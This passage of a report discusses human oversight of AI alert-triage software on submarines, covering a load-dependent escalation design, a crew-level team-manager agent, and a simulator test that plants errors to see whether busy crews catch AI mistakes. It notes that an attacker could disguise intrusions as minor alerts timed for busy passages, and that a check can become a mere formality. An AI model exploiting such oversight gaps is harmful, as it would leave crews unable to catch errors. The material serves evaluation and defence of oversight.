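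The system would estimate the chance of a genuine attack separately, mainly from whether the submarine has communication links open. High load would raise the bar for showing the operator a minor alert, and open links would lower it. For each alert, the software would choose between four actions:

1. Handle the alert itself and record what it did.
2. Ask the operator to check the riskiest step in its reasoning.
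3. Ask the operator to check all of its reasoning.
4. Pass the alert to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

The second action is a useful option besides referring a case or keeping it, because a busy operator may have time for one question but not a full review. It works only if the software can identify the step most likely to be wrong.

Nobody has tested this design. The designers describe its central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis, and they chose the thresholds as starting points. An attacker who knew the rules could also disguise an intrusion as a minor alert and time it for a busy passage. The design leaves out some signals that an attacker could manipulate, but an enemy can still increase the number of contacts around a submarine by sending ships. The record of hidden alerts and the forced reviews are therefore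 essential to the proposal.

The UK's Intelligent Ship project, which Tate and Cooke describe, addresses the whole crew. Its ideas include looking for "hot spots" in the work of a team of people and software agents, and having a team-manager agent help organise that work. Such an agent could be more useful than software that watches one operator, because it could pass a check to a colleague who has time. It would also be another adviser whose output somebody has to check. If it moved a half-finished check to a second operator without the evidence the first had gathered, it could double the work. These ideas are proposals, and a trial would need to count the time people spend supervising the agent.

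### Testing oversight at full load

The table of changes failed only when people had other work to do, so a test of oversight needs to include that work. It also needs errors whose answers the testers know, because nobody can count the mistakes that a crew misses in ordinary service. A navy could run the test in a simulator as follows:

1. Take the rate of contacts, radio calls and authorisations from the busiest recorded exercises. Run one session at that rate and another at half of it, with every duty included.
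2. Plant a few errors in the AI's output without announcing when. Include false warnings, missed attackers and wrong labels with high confidence. Let some of them also affect the display that the operator would use for checking.
3. Run the same scenarios with the AI alone and with the crew alone.
4. Count the errors that the crew corrects in time for the correction to be useful, and the correct advice that it wrongly rejects.
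5. Record how late the other duties are, and how long each check takes.
6. Keep everyone in the results, including people who fall behind.

The comparison in the third step shows whether the person adds anything. Most crews will score well with an AI that is right 95% of the time, even if they approve everything it recommends. If crew and AI together do no better than the AI alone at full load, the human check is a formality at that load, even if it works well on a quiet watch.

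Planted errors have to be rare enough that operators do not start to expect them, so the test needs many operators or sessions. If 30 operators each meet two errors at each load, the test provides 60 errors per load. That is enough to detect a fall in the share of errors caught from 90% to 60%, but detecting a fall to 80% would take about 200 errors per load. Some sessions should contain no planted errors, so that operators cannot assume a test session includes them. On a real ship, testers should plant errors only in simulated contacts, since a false label on a real aircraft could get someone killed.

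The navy should set two pass marks before the test, one for the share of errors that the crew corrects in time and one for the delay to other duties. It needs both because a crew could meet the first by ignoring the radio, or the second by approving everything the AI recommends. If a crew fails at full load, the navy can refer fewer cases, add a person or hand some duties to software, and then test again. Commanders could use the highest load at which crews meet both marks as a measured limit on how much to assign to one operator. The navy would need to repeat the test after a major software update, because an adviser that makes different mistakes may need different checks.
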